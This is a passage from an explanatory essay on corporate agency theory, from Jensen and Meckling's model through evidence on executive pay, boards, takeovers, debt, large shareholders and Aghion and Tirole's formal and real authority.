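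In the model, the founder also decides on investment and finance only once. In practice, he may want to sell more shares in five years, and a reputation for exploiting shareholders would lower the price. Jensen and Meckling expected this to make treating shareholders well more profitable and so reduce agency costs. But it could not eliminate them, because a manager close to retirement has little left to gain from a good reputation and cannot fully guarantee what his successor will do.

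The result about who bears agency costs depends most directly on the assumption that buyers predict the manager's response without bias. Buyers may be wrong about individual companies, but their errors must be as likely in one direction as the other, and unrelated from one company to the next.

Finally, the model has a single manager who owns part of the company. Jensen and Meckling wrote that one of its most serious limitations was that they had not applied it to very large corporations whose managers own little or nothing, and Stulz agrees that it is a theory of the entrepreneurial firm. In the worked example, a founder who isn't monitored takes 4/α million dollars of perquisites. That is $16 million if he keeps a quarter of the shares, and $100 million, the whole value of the company, if he keeps 4 per cent. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned far less than 4 per cent, but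 the railroad kept operating, so something other than ownership must have been restraining them. The model can't be used to identify what it was or how well it worked.

### Is the outcome efficient?

Jensen and Meckling argued that agency costs are compatible with efficiency, or Pareto optimality, which means that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The founder who creates these costs also bears them, so he has an incentive to keep them low, and he sells shares only if he gains more than they cost him. Jensen and Meckling compared calling the separation of ownership and control wasteful to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. Demsetz had already named this mistake the "Nirvana" approach, because it compares a real arrangement with an unattainable one.

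Jensen and Meckling were right to reject that comparison. A company worth $94.5 million under an audited manager is not wasteful just because a perfectly obedient manager would make it worth more. But the impossibility of perfection does not show that the existing arrangement is the best possible one. They conceded in a footnote that if someone found a feasible alternative with net benefits, the corporation would not be optimal. They added that whoever found it would have to explain why it had not already replaced the corporation.

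In their conclusion, they relied on the corporation's survival in competition with other forms of organisation. Millions of people had voluntarily bought shares when they could have bought bonds. Fama and Jensen (1983) later attributed this survival partly to the benefits of letting some people specialise in managing and others in bearing risk. Jensen and Smith (1985), in *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, weighed the advantages of sharing risk against agency costs.

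Survival is good evidence that shares are worth having, but weaker evidence that agency costs are as low as they could be. When Friedman and others claimed that competition forces companies to maximise profit, Jensen and Meckling replied that a company with agency costs will not be driven out by competitors whose agency costs are just as high. For the same reason, a wasteful arrangement can survive if every company has it.

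Free riding can also prevent a better arrangement from developing on its own. Suppose a common accounting standard would cost $100 million to develop and save each of 1,000 founders $0.3 million on audits. The founders as a group would gain, but none would pay for it alone. A stock exchange might develop the standard and recover the cost from the companies it lists, or a government might require one. Each founder may therefore be minimising his own agency costs under the existing rules even though better rules are possible.

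The comparison with iron ore is misleading here. Jensen and Meckling wrote in their conclusion that agency costs depend on statutes, court decisions and human ingenuity in writing contracts, while the amount of ore in the ground doesn't depend on legislation.

### Do later shareholders pay?

The theorem covers the founder's first sale of shares, and the result changes if he sells again. Suppose he has sold half the company for $46 million, as before, and now sells half of his remaining shares, which leaves him with a quarter. His perquisites rise to $16 million and the company's value falls from $92 million to $84 million. The first buyer's half is now worth $42 million, a loss of $4 million. The founder's own shares also lose $4 million, but he gets another $8 million of perquisites, which he values at $2.77 million, so his welfare falls by only $1.23 million. He will sell if having cash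 instead of shares is worth more than $1.23 million to him, even though the earlier buyer loses over three times that amount.

A buyer who expected the second sale would have offered only $42 million at the start, and the founder would again have borne the whole cost. He would have a reason to promise not to sell more shares, if he could make the promise binding. But if the buyer did not expect the second sale, the founder could impose costs on someone else, and Jensen and Meckling's argument for efficiency would not apply to his decision.

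Unexpected conduct has the same effect. If everyone expected $8 million of perquisites but the manager takes $12 million, the company is worth $88 million and the outsiders' half falls from $46 million to $44 million. Whoever holds those shares at the time loses the $2 million, even if they bought them from the first buyer only a week before.

Jensen and Meckling could reply that other managers will take less than expected, so an investor with shares in many companies should come out roughly even. This is a good reply about one extravagant manager, but it fails if a court decision or a new law makes managers everywhere harder to dismiss, because all of the investor's companies then lose value together. And the extravagant manager has no reason to stop just because investors break even. The founder paid, through the price at the first sale, for the conduct that buyers expected then. Later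 managers never sold those shares, so they bear the cost of their own conduct only through whatever shares they hold.

Jensen and Meckling also qualified the idea that the founder bears the agency costs. They wrote in a footnote that one could say the project bears them, because nobody undertakes a project that isn't profitable enough to cover them. They preferred to name the founder because he has the incentive to reduce these costs. But if he abandons the expansion, workers could miss out on jobs and customers on products, and he doesn't take these losses into account when he decides.

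### How other economists received the paper

*On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) traces Jensen and Meckling's paper to a conference in Interlaken, Switzerland, where Karl Brunner, their colleague at Rochester, wanted American economists to debate Europeans further to the left. He asked Jensen and Meckling for a controversial lecture like Friedman's 1970 article on business and profit. They agreed with Friedman that executives are the shareholders' agents, but as they worked on the lecture, they increasingly doubted that companies actually maximise profit.

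Jensen and Meckling finished a draft in 1973 and presented it to their colleagues before the conference in 1974. Some of the audience accused them of plagiarising Alchian, who had made similar arguments at a 1968 symposium they had both attended. George Benston, who also taught at Rochester, said accountants had been discussing the problem for decades as "stewardship". Jensen recalled Meckling saying afterwards that they had failed to convince their colleagues.

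Benston was right that the problem was old. Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with Adam Smith's complaint about directors who manage other people's money. Gindis thinks the audience missed what was new in the paper, especially its precise account of agency costs and its comparison of ownership structures.

A seminar in Chicago in early 1975 went no better, and the *Bell Journal of Economics* rejected the paper later that year. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama then sent Jensen an unsolicited acceptance on behalf of the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Jensen edited and had founded with help from Fama and Robert Merton. Jensen put the paper first in the issue. Its acceptance was not a very independent test of its quality, although the authors thank an anonymous referee.

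The paper appeared during a political fight over large corporations. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wanted the federal government to charter them, and a Senate committee held hearings in 1976. Gindis thinks Jensen and Meckling defined the firm as a legal fiction partly in response to such campaigns, because the definition implies that any cost the government imposes on a corporation falls on individuals. In *Can the Corporation Survive?* (1978), they wrongly predicted that government would destroy the large corporations of the time by weakening the contracts behind them.

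Gindis says that economists often cited the definition but seldom used it, while lawyers trained in economics built a new theory of company law on it. That theory includes Easterbrook and Fischel's view of the company as a set of contracts. Stulz counted 137,380 Google Scholar citations of the paper as of early 2025. Only 13 of the 53 economists who won the Nobel prize between 2000 and 2024 had each received more citations than that for all their work. Jensen liked to measure success by citations, although colleagues pointed out that a paper can be wrong and still have many.

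### Did Jensen change his mind?

Jensen spent much of the 1980s and early 1990s studying companies whose agency costs he considered too high, and remedies such as debt, takeovers and different pay for executives. One of his examples was oil companies that used the profits from high oil prices to buy unrelated businesses, at their shareholders' expense. This work is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the 1976 claim about efficiency. If a different arrangement would have stopped those purchases at little cost, it was the feasible alternative that the footnote required. The footnote also required an explanation of why the better arrangement had not been adopted, and Jensen could blame entrenched managers and the rules that protected them.

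From the late 1990s Jensen wrote about integrity and "enlightened value maximization". After he died in 2024, the journalist Adrian Wooldridge wrote that Jensen had undergone "the equivalent of a religious conversion" and come to regret some of his earlier ideas. Stulz disputes this, arguing that Jensen still judged companies by their value but came to think that managers could not raise it just by announcing that they would maximise it. They needed a vision or strategy that other people would work towards, with value as the measure of success. Stulz is clearly an admirer, but Jensen's 2001 argument that nobody can sensibly maximise several things at once supports his reading.

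A less dramatic change, in Jensen's view of market efficiency, matters more for the 1976 theory. In 1978 he wrote that no proposition in economics had more solid evidence behind it than the efficient market hypothesis, which says that share prices quickly reflect the available information. Stulz reports that Jensen later paid increasing attention to market inefficiencies and studied the agency costs that arise when shares are overvalued. Overvaluation undermines the result that the seller bears the agency costs, because buyers pay too much, as the naive buyer of the founder's shares did.

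## What keeps managers in check, and how well does it work?

In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager behaves well because he owns much of the company. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned almost none of it, and most chief executives of large companies today own almost none of theirs. Economists have therefore looked for other restraints, such as pay, boards of directors, managers' job prospects, takeovers, debt and large shareholders. All of them seem to have some effect, but its size is hard to measure because companies choose most of these arrangements themselves.

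### Pay that follows results

A board that cannot see how well a manager is working can pay him according to results. But results also depend on luck, and Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that pay should therefore depend on any signal that adds information about what the manager did, and on nothing else.

Suppose an oil company's profit rises by $20 million whenever the price of oil goes up by a dollar a barrel. One year oil rises by $5 and profit rises by $130 million. The manager had no influence on the oil price, but the board should still look at it, because it accounts for $100 million of the increase. Only the other $30 million is evidence about the manager. We can write profit as p = a + δo + u, where a is the manager's contribution, o is the oil price, δ is the effect of that price on profit, and u is luck that nobody can observe. In the standard model, the best contract pays a fixed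 sum plus a fraction of p − δo. Tying the manager's pay to the oil price as well would make his income riskier, so he would want higher average pay, and it would not improve his decisions.

In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated how much chief executives gained from good results, counting salary, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. At large American companies between 1974 and 1986, a chief executive's wealth rose by $3.25 when shareholders' wealth rose by $1,000, and most of the incentive came from the shares he already owned. A chief executive who spent $1 million of the company's money on an unnecessary jet would therefore lose about $3,250. Jensen and Murphy hypothesized that political pressure stopped boards from paying very large rewards for very good results.

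Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman objected in 1998 that a tiny percentage of a huge company is still a lot of money. *Executive Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) tracks both the percentage and the dollar value of the median S&P 500 chief executive's stake, weighting options by how much their value moves with the share price. The stake was 0.37 per cent of the company in 1992, 0.74 per cent in 2002 and 0.34 per cent in 2014. In 2014 dollars, it was worth $19 million in 1992, $97 million in 2000 and $67 million in 2014. By 2014 the percentage was back to about the level that worried Jensen and Murphy, but the dollar value had more than tripled since 1992.

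The relevant measure depends on the decision. At 2014 ownership levels, a chief executive who takes $1 million of perquisites loses $3,400, whatever the size of the company. One who raises the company's value by 1 per cent by reorganising it gains $670,000. Edmans and his colleagues conclude that chief executives now have good reason to restructure their companies but may still gain from wasting money on perquisites, and that direct monitoring would restrain this waste better than pay.

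### Pay for luck

Holmström's principle can be tested, because some kinds of luck are easy to observe. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. Oil prices changed a great deal in those years for reasons outside American executives' control, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to produce more at the end of 1985. They first estimated how much of each company's performance came from the oil price, and then how pay responded to that part alone. If boards filtered out luck, pay would not respond to it.

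A 1 per cent rise in shareholders' wealth raised the chief executive's pay by about 0.38 per cent in general, and by about 0.35 per cent when the rise came from the oil price. Bertrand and Mullainathan found much the same in 792 large companies from 1984 to 1991, using exchange rates and the average results of each industry as their measures of luck. Salaries and bonuses responded to luck, as did option grants. Boards can adjust bonuses every year, so they could have filtered out the luck.

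Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that many chief executives in effect set their own pay and worry mainly about shareholders noticing. Shareholders notice less in good years, whatever the cause. But pay might also rise in an oil boom because executives become more valuable to other employers and a company has to pay more to keep them. If so, pay should fall again in a slump. In twelve of the seventeen years for which they could compare changes, average pay and the oil price moved in the same direction. In the other five, the oil price fell and pay rose.

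Pay for luck also can't be explained as a reward for executives who foresee a change in the oil price and prepare for it. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured how pay changed at the average company, and an executive who did only as well as all the others had shown no special foresight. They took more seriously the possibility that boards can't tell how much of a good year is luck.

*As Luck Would Have It*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that more recent research on energy companies found the same pattern. A 10 per cent rise in oil prices increased executives' pay by 2 per cent, and pay was nearly as sensitive to oil prices as to changes in the company's market value generally.

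Pay for luck costs shareholders money, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do well. An executive whose pay rises with the company's value, whatever the cause, still gains when his own work raises that value. Pay for luck is stronger evidence against the idea that shareholders, or boards acting faithfully for them, design the contracts.

### What the measure leaves out

In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom found a different problem with incentive pay, which arises even when the board measures results accurately. In most jobs, some parts are much harder to measure than others, and a bonus for the easily measured parts can draw effort away from the rest. Suppose a factory manager divides 50 hours a week between winning orders, which the company counts every month, and maintaining the machines, whose condition shows only years later. On a fixed salary, he does what seems sensible and spends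 20 hours on maintenance. When the company offers a bonus for orders, he spends all 50 hours on them. If an hour of selling is worth $100 to the company and an hour of maintenance $150, the company gains $2,000 a week from the extra selling but loses $3,000 from the neglected machines, and it also has to pay the bonus.

A company in this position may do better with a fixed salary, even though the count of orders is perfectly accurate. It can also split the job between one person whose pay depends heavily on sales and another who gets a fixed salary for maintenance. The argument holds only if the tasks compete for the manager's time or attention and he is willing to do some maintenance without a reward for it. If he would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed salary would not get the machines maintained.

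Executives seem to favour the measures their pay depends on. Edmans and his colleagues report that when a grant of cash or shares depends on an accounting target, unusually many companies finish just above it. Executives appear to reach the target partly by cutting research and other discretionary spending.

Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found better evidence of cause and effect. A new American accounting rule required companies to record an expense for options that executives could not yet exercise. It took effect in 2005 or 2006, depending on when a company's financial year ended, which presumably had nothing to do with its investment opportunities. To avoid the expense, some companies let executives exercise their options early, which gave the executives more reason to care about the short-term share price. These companies cut research and capital spending, and their share prices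 rose at first and later fell.

Edmans and his colleagues stress that such findings don't show that companies would do better without incentive pay. Boards can instead change its terms, for example by making executives wait longer for their shares. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term incentives narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. The outcome of a close vote is largely chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where the proposals passed, profitability dipped slightly at first and then rose. But long waits can keep most of an executive's wealth tied up in one company, and he may then turn down risky projects that would be good for shareholders.

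### Boards that approve what others propose

Incentive pay is meant to make managers want to decide well, and a board can also block their bad decisions. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decisions into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring it by measuring the results and settling the rewards. The same people usually propose and carry out a decision, because both steps need the same detailed knowledge. Fama and Jensen argued that if these people do not bear most of the gains and losses, an organisation will survive only if somebody else does the approving and monitoring.

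Suppose the head of a chemicals division wants a new plant. He knows the market and the engineering, so he draws up the plan and, if the board approves it, builds the plant. Some years later, the board compares the plant's profits with what he promised. Auditors apply the same separation of duties when they advise that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the payments. In a small business where one or two people know everything that matters, a separate person to approve their decisions would mostly get in the way. Fama and Jensen expected those people to propose, approve, carry out and review decisions themselves, and to own the business as well.

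The board has to judge a plan largely on information from the person who proposed it. Fama and Jensen therefore expected several top managers to sit on the board, since each knows something about the others' work. They also expected the board to protect these managers from dismissal by one another, so that they could speak freely. Outside directors would settle disagreements among the managers, set their pay and look for replacements.

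For evidence, Fama and Jensen compared different kinds of organisation. A charity has no shareholders, and nobody can take it over, but it has a board that can dismiss its chief executive. Large law and accounting partnerships have boards too, but only partners sit on them, because the owners are experts and have little need for outsiders to protect them. The comparison makes it plausible that separate approval is worth having, but it does not show how well company boards do the job.

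Outside directors may not keep managers in check, because managers often choose them. Fama and Jensen thought this natural in a well-run company, since managers know what expertise the board lacks. They expected outside directors, most of whom had senior jobs elsewhere, to protect their reputations as capable monitors. But a director who wants to be invited onto more boards may do better with a reputation for being agreeable.

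Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis tested whether board independence matters. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent and that independent directors control nominations. Some companies already complied, and others had to change their boards. At the companies that had to change, the link between poor performance and chief executives being forced out grew stronger, relative to the companies that already complied. This is good evidence that it matters who picks the directors, but it doesn't show that the boards dismissed the right people or that the companies did better afterwards.

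Researchers also disagree about how often boards dismiss chief executives for poor results. Companies rarely announce that they have fired a chief executive, and studies that counted only openly forced departures found that performance had a modest effect on dismissals. Jensen and Murphy, among others, concluded that dismissal was not an important incentive. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen later estimated that 38 to 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well. If they are right, many retirements that appeared voluntary were forced.

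### The market for managers

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers also restrain themselves because they want good jobs in the future. Other employers can see how a company performs, and they will offer its managers less if it does badly. In the extreme case Fama analysed, a manager's future pay falls by enough to cancel everything he gained by neglecting his work, so it would not matter that he owned no shares.

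Steven Kaplan and David Reishus tested part of this idea in 1990 by studying companies that had cut their dividends, usually because of poor results. Their top executives were about half as likely as other executives to receive new seats on other companies' boards. This result also supports Fama and Jensen's view of outside directors' reputations. But a missed board seat is a small punishment for running a large company badly, and some of these executives may have been unlucky.

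Reputation also restrains managers less as they near the end of their careers, as Holmström pointed out in a reply to Fama. Suppose a bad decision lowers a manager's future pay by $50,000 a year. Ignoring interest, a 35-year-old with thirty years left to work loses $1.5 million, while a 63-year-old who will retire in two years loses $100,000. The average chief executive among Bertrand and Mullainathan's large companies was 57, so the managers with the most power to do harm had relatively few years left in which a bad decision could reduce their pay.

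Companies may make up for this with other incentives. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found in 1992 that chief executives' pay became more sensitive to performance the longer they had been in the job. Edmans and his colleagues note another possible explanation. If a company spreads each reward over the rest of a manager's career, it has fewer years to spread it over as the manager nears retirement, so each year's pay has to respond more to performance.

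### Takeovers and the holdout problem

The lawyer Henry Manne argued in 1965 that the stock market disciplines managers. If they run a company badly, its share price falls below what it could be under better management. Someone who thinks he can do better can buy the shares, replace the managers and profit when the price rises. The worse the managers are, the more he stands to make. Managers who want to keep their jobs have to keep the share price up, even if their shareholders never attend a meeting.

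Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart found a serious gap in this argument in 1980. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each under its present managers and would be worth $130 under a bidder. The bidder offers $115 a share, on condition that he gets a majority. Everyone would gain if the shareholders accepted. But each small shareholder can reason that their few shares won't affect the result. If the bid fails, each share is still worth $100, whether or not they offered it. If the bid succeeds, they get $115 for a share they sell, while a share they keep is worth $130. So nobody sells, and the bid fails. To succeed, the bidder would have to offer the full $130, and he would then lose whatever he spent on making the bid.

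This is free riding again, but here each small shareholder waits for the others to sell rather than for them to pay for a campaign. Grossman and Hart proposed letting a successful bidder take part of the company's value for himself. If he may take $20 a share from anyone who does not sell, a share that would have been worth $130 after the takeover will be worth only $110 to someone who keeps it. Shareholders will then accept $111, and the bidder makes $19 on each share.

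The same permission that makes good takeovers easier can also help a bidder who would run the company worse. Suppose the company is worth $100 a share now but would be worth only $95 under the new bidder, who may also take $20 a share from those who do not sell. They would be left with $75, so he can offer $80. Each shareholder does better to sell if the others do, so they could all end up accepting $80 for shares that were worth $100.

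In practice, many takeovers succeed. American law often lets a bidder who has gained control force the remaining shareholders to sell in a merger, so they cannot count on keeping their shares and getting the full benefit of the improvement. Jensen surveyed the evidence in 1984 and found that shareholders of the companies taken over had gained about 30 per cent on average, measured by comparing each share's price around the announcement with movements in the market. According to Stulz, the results for buyers are less clear, and some lose heavily, but the two companies together usually gain in value. Sellers get most of the gain, as Grossman and Hart's reasoning would predict, although competition between bidders would have the same effect.

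A higher share price in a takeover does not prove that the new managers are better. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some of the gain comes from workers, when a new owner breaks informal promises about wages or jobs that the old managers would have kept. Managers may also buy another company because they want a bigger one to run. Jensen criticised oil companies for buying unrelated businesses, and those purchases were takeovers too, so takeovers can result from agency costs as well as remedy them.

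### What happened when states made takeovers harder?

In a 2003 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan tried to measure how the threat of a takeover affects what managers do. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that barred a hostile buyer for several years from merging with a company or selling many of its assets. These laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in the same state, exposed to the same local recessions, when only one belonged to a company covered by such a law.

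Wages rose at companies covered by the new laws, especially for white-collar workers. These companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Their managers seemed to prefer what Bertrand and Mullainathan called a quiet life, with fewer fights over wages and closures. Baumol and Marris had expected managers without close supervision to expand the business instead.

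Later researchers doubted that the laws had changed much. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan pointed out that boards already had a stronger defence, the poison pill, which they could adopt without a shareholder vote. It lets every shareholder except the hostile buyer buy new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a certain size. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry added that some companies had lobbied for the laws, and that other statutes and court decisions had changed companies' protection from takeovers at about the same time. Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined hostile takeovers from 1965 to 2014 and found that laws of the type Bertrand and Mullainathan had studied had no discernible effect on their number.

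Holger Spamann pointed out that about half of all public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a comparison of states depends heavily on whatever else happened to Delaware companies. When he tested randomly invented laws by the usual method, about a fifth appeared to have a statistically significant effect, at a level where only a twentieth should. Bertrand and Mullainathan may still be right that managers like a quiet life, but it is now hard to attribute their results to the takeover laws.

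Another study used Delaware court decisions from around 1995 that made it easier for companies to resist hostile bids. Edmans and his colleagues report that Frederick Bereskin and David Cicero found that chief executives' pay rose by 33 per cent at Delaware companies that had a staggered board and no large outside shareholder. Pay at competitors from other states then rose by 34 per cent, perhaps because they had to match it. But this evidence again comes from one state, and from a decade when executives' pay was rising quickly nearly everywhere.

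### Debt

Takeovers are expensive, and Jensen argued in 1986 that debt could prevent some waste by managers without one. He worried about what he called free cash flow, the money a company has left after funding all its worthwhile projects. Suppose a company brings in $100 million a year and has good uses for only $40 million. If its managers put the other $60 million into ventures worth 80 cents per dollar spent, shareholders lose $12 million a year. The managers could promise to pay the $60 million out as dividends instead, but they could cut the dividend later.

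Now suppose the company borrows $600 million at 10 per cent interest and immediately pays that money out to shareholders. It then has to pay $60 million in interest every year, so there is nothing left to waste. Managers who miss an interest payment may lose the company to its lenders, a much more serious threat than a complaint from a shareholder with 0.34 per cent.

Olivier Blanchard, Florencio López-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer tested Jensen's worry in 1994 by studying eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, which were mostly poor. On the whole, the managers kept it or spent it, often on acquisitions that failed, instead of giving it to the shareholders. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that the chief executives' pay also rose. The sample is small, but because the cash came from lawsuits, the evidence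 is cleaner than a comparison of companies that have a lot of cash with companies that have little.

The best-known evidence that debt keeps managers in check comes from leveraged buyouts, in which a small group borrows heavily to buy all of a company's shares. Kaplan studied 76 large buyouts by managers between 1980 and 1986 and found that operating income rose over the next three years while capital spending fell. These changes can't be attributed to debt alone, because the managers also ended up with much larger stakes, and a few owners with a great deal of money at risk were watching them.

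Debt payments don't adjust to a company's income or investment opportunities. If the example company's income falls to $50 million, it cannot pay its interest even if it stops investing. And if it finds good uses for $60 million instead of $40 million, it has to raise the difference from outsiders. Stewart Myers showed in 1977 that shareholders of a heavily indebted company may refuse to pay for a good project, because most of the benefit would go to the lenders. Jensen himself recommended heavy debt only for companies with plenty of cash and few ways to grow, and thought the ordinary public company still suited businesses with more good projects than cash.

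### Large shareholders

Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1986 how a large shareholder can get around the holdout problem. In the takeover example, a bidder had to pay $130 for shares that would be worth $130. Suppose he already owns 10 per cent of the company, or 100,000 shares. Each of them gains $30 if the takeover succeeds, so he makes $3 million even if he pays full price for all the rest. If the bid costs $1 million, he will go ahead. He would break even with a stake of only about 3.3 per cent. Instead of bidding himself, he can also sell his block to someone who will.

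A large shareholder can also watch managers more closely. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with their measure of pay for luck. They defined a large shareholder as anyone other than the chief executive who held more than 5 per cent of the shares. The average company had about one, and less than a quarter of these shareholders sat on the board. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent but hardly changed pay for performance in general. The effect of large shareholders on pay for luck was greater where the chief executive had been in office for a long time.

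This result is hard to explain if pay for luck is good for shareholders. An oil executive who becomes more valuable in a boom would cost just as much at a company with a large shareholder. But large shareholders choose which companies to invest in and whether to join the board, so these companies may have differed from others to begin with. A large shareholder may also use its influence at the expense of small ones, for example by making the company buy from another business the shareholder owns. And managers may stop looking for new ideas if someone is always checking on them.

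### Does separation lower performance overall?

If these checks were weak, companies that managers control should earn less than companies with a dominant owner. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this for the 1982 conference at Stanford where Means answered his critics. Using figures available to economists in the 1930s, they compared executive pay and profits at the two kinds of company and found no significant difference in either. They also remarked on how readily economists had accepted Berle and Means's conclusions without checking them.

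In a larger study in 1985, Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn compared the holdings of the largest shareholders in 511 American companies with the companies' profits from 1976 to 1980. They found that profits did not depend on how concentrated ownership was. They explained this by arguing that owners choose different levels of concentration for different businesses.

Suppose an electric utility does best with scattered shareholders, because regulators already watch its managers and its profits are steady. A toy maker does best with one large owner, because its business changes quickly and somebody has to judge how the managers respond. If each has the ownership that suits it, both may earn 10 per cent, and a researcher who compares them will see no link between ownership and returns. But if the toy maker's owner had to sell to thousands of small investors, the company's return might fall to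 7 per cent.

Some of Demsetz and Lehn's other findings fit this explanation. Ownership was more dispersed in utilities and banks, which the government regulates, and more concentrated in companies whose results were unstable. It was also more concentrated in sports clubs and media companies, where an owner may enjoy having his way for its own sake, as Philip Wrigley apparently did when he refused to install lights for the Chicago Cubs.

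Demsetz and Lehn's explanation is persuasive as a warning about comparing ownership with profits, but weaker as a reason to think that each company has the best owners it could have. A founder who sells more shares than earlier buyers expected may be doing what is best for himself at their expense. Demsetz and Lehn would also have found no relation between ownership and profits if ownership made no difference.

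Randall Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found a more complicated pattern in 1988. For 371 of the largest American companies in 1980, they calculated the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing the company's assets. The ratio rose as the directors' combined stake went from nothing to 5 per cent, fell between 5 and 25 per cent, and then rose again more slowly. They suggested that a stake gives directors a reason to raise the company's value, but a larger stake also makes them harder to remove. Above 25 per cent, directors may already be about as secure as they can be, so a larger stake mostly gives them more reason to raise the company's value.

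That would explain why Demsetz and Lehn found no relationship when they looked for a straight-line one. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too. Executives may hold on to their shares because the company has good prospects, which also raise its market value. In a 1999 study, Charles Himmelberg, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia followed the same companies over several years so that lasting differences between companies could not affect the comparison. With those differences removed, they could not conclude that changes in managers' ownership affected performance.

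Ideally, researchers would change the ownership of some companies at random. Edmans and his colleagues write that almost nothing comparable exists even for pay contracts. One exception comes from companies that grant options under multi-year plans, where the grant's value often jumps when a new plan begins. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend used these jumps and found that executives took more risks when they received more options. This shows that incentives change what managers do, although risk-taking can help or hurt shareholders.

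Shai Bernstein came closer to a test of ownership itself in 2015. He studied companies that had filed to sell shares to the public for the first time, and compared those that went ahead with those that withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls in the weeks after they file. Because these market movements have little to do with the quality of a company's research, he used them to isolate the effect of going public. Companies that went public produced less important inventions afterwards, as measured by how often later patents cited theirs, and many of their best inventors left. But they also hired new inventors and bought inventions from other companies, so Bernstein did not conclude that going public made them worse at innovation overall. The study is weak evidence about a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad, which had no large owner left, because founders often keep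 large stakes when their companies go public.

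## What happens when managers know much more than owners?

Someone who inherits a whole chemicals company can replace the board at once, because there are no other shareholders to persuade. But when her managers ask for $40 million to build a new kind of plant, she may have no idea whether it will work.

Even if her managers are honest, they may be unable to tell her what they know. Fama and Jensen use the term "specific information" for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. For example, a manager can't convey twenty years of experience in chemical engineering in an afternoon's presentation.

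### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how an owner can keep the right to decide (formal authority) but lose effective control over the decisions (real authority).

In their model, an owner and a manager can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and some would be disastrous, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The owner studies the projects and has probability E of learning what they are worth. The manager has probability e of learning this. The owner's best project earns her a profit of B, but the manager may prefer another one, perhaps because it is easier to carry out or better for his career. In the simplest version, his favourite is also hers with probability c, and otherwise it earns her nothing.

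If the owner keeps formal authority, she chooses her own favourite whenever she knows which one it is. When she doesn't know, she approves whatever an informed manager proposes. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect a profit of

EB + (1 − E)ecB.

If she delegates the decision, an informed manager chooses his favourite and she cannot overrule him. She gets her way only if she knows the projects and he doesn't, because he then accepts her suggestion. Her expected profit is

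ecB + (1 − e)EB.

Suppose the best project is worth $100 million and the manager's choice suits the owner 60 per cent of the time. The manager has a 90 per cent chance of understanding the projects, and the owner has a 10 per cent chance. The owner can expect $58.6 million (10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 60) if she keeps formal authority and $55 million (54 + 0.1 × 10) if she delegates.

The difference between the two formulas is Ee(1 − c)B, which here comes to $3.6 million. Formal authority therefore changes the result only when both people understand the projects and want different ones. The table shows what happens as the owner's chance of understanding them falls and everything else stays the same:

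| Owner's chance of understanding the projects | Profit if she keeps formal authority ($ million) | Profit if she delegates ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| 10% | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| 1% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| 0% | 54.0 | 54.0 |

An owner who never understands the projects gains nothing from the right to choose among them. The manager has all the real authority, even though she still signs the papers. Her profit is then ecB, so it rises when the manager knows more, but even a manager who always understands the projects would bring her only $60 million on average. To get more than that, she needs a higher c, which means a manager who more often wants what she wants. Aghion and Tirole treat c as fixed, but they mention that an owner might raise it through recruitment, training, career prospects or rules that limit the manager's options.

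The figures so far are based on the manager working equally hard under both arrangements. He probably works harder if nobody can overrule him, because he is sure to get the project he has found. If delegation raised his chance of understanding the projects from 90 to 98 per cent, the owner would expect $59 million from delegating, slightly more than from keeping formal authority. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect owners to keep decisions in fields they already know well, and to delegate new kinds of decisions and those that matter more to the manager than to the owner. They regard this as realistic but admit they have little systematic evidence.

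### Approving what you cannot check

In the model, it is sensible for the owner to approve a proposal without understanding it, because at worst the manager's proposal brings the owner neither a gain nor a loss.

Now suppose the owner loses money on a project that doesn't suit her. If the loss is $50 million, an unread proposal is still worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50, or $40 million on average, and she should approve it. If the loss is $150 million, the average falls to zero. If it is $200 million, the average is minus $20 million, so an owner who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones should refuse them all.

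In that last case, formal authority is valuable even to an owner who knows nothing. If the manager could decide alone, she would lose $18 million on average, since he finds a project 90 per cent of the time. With the right to refuse, she can reject every proposal and lose nothing. So formal authority is worthless to an ignorant owner only if she would never want to refuse a proposal. But refusing everything is a poor way to run a company, because it also stops the 60 per cent of proposals that would have earned her $100 million each.

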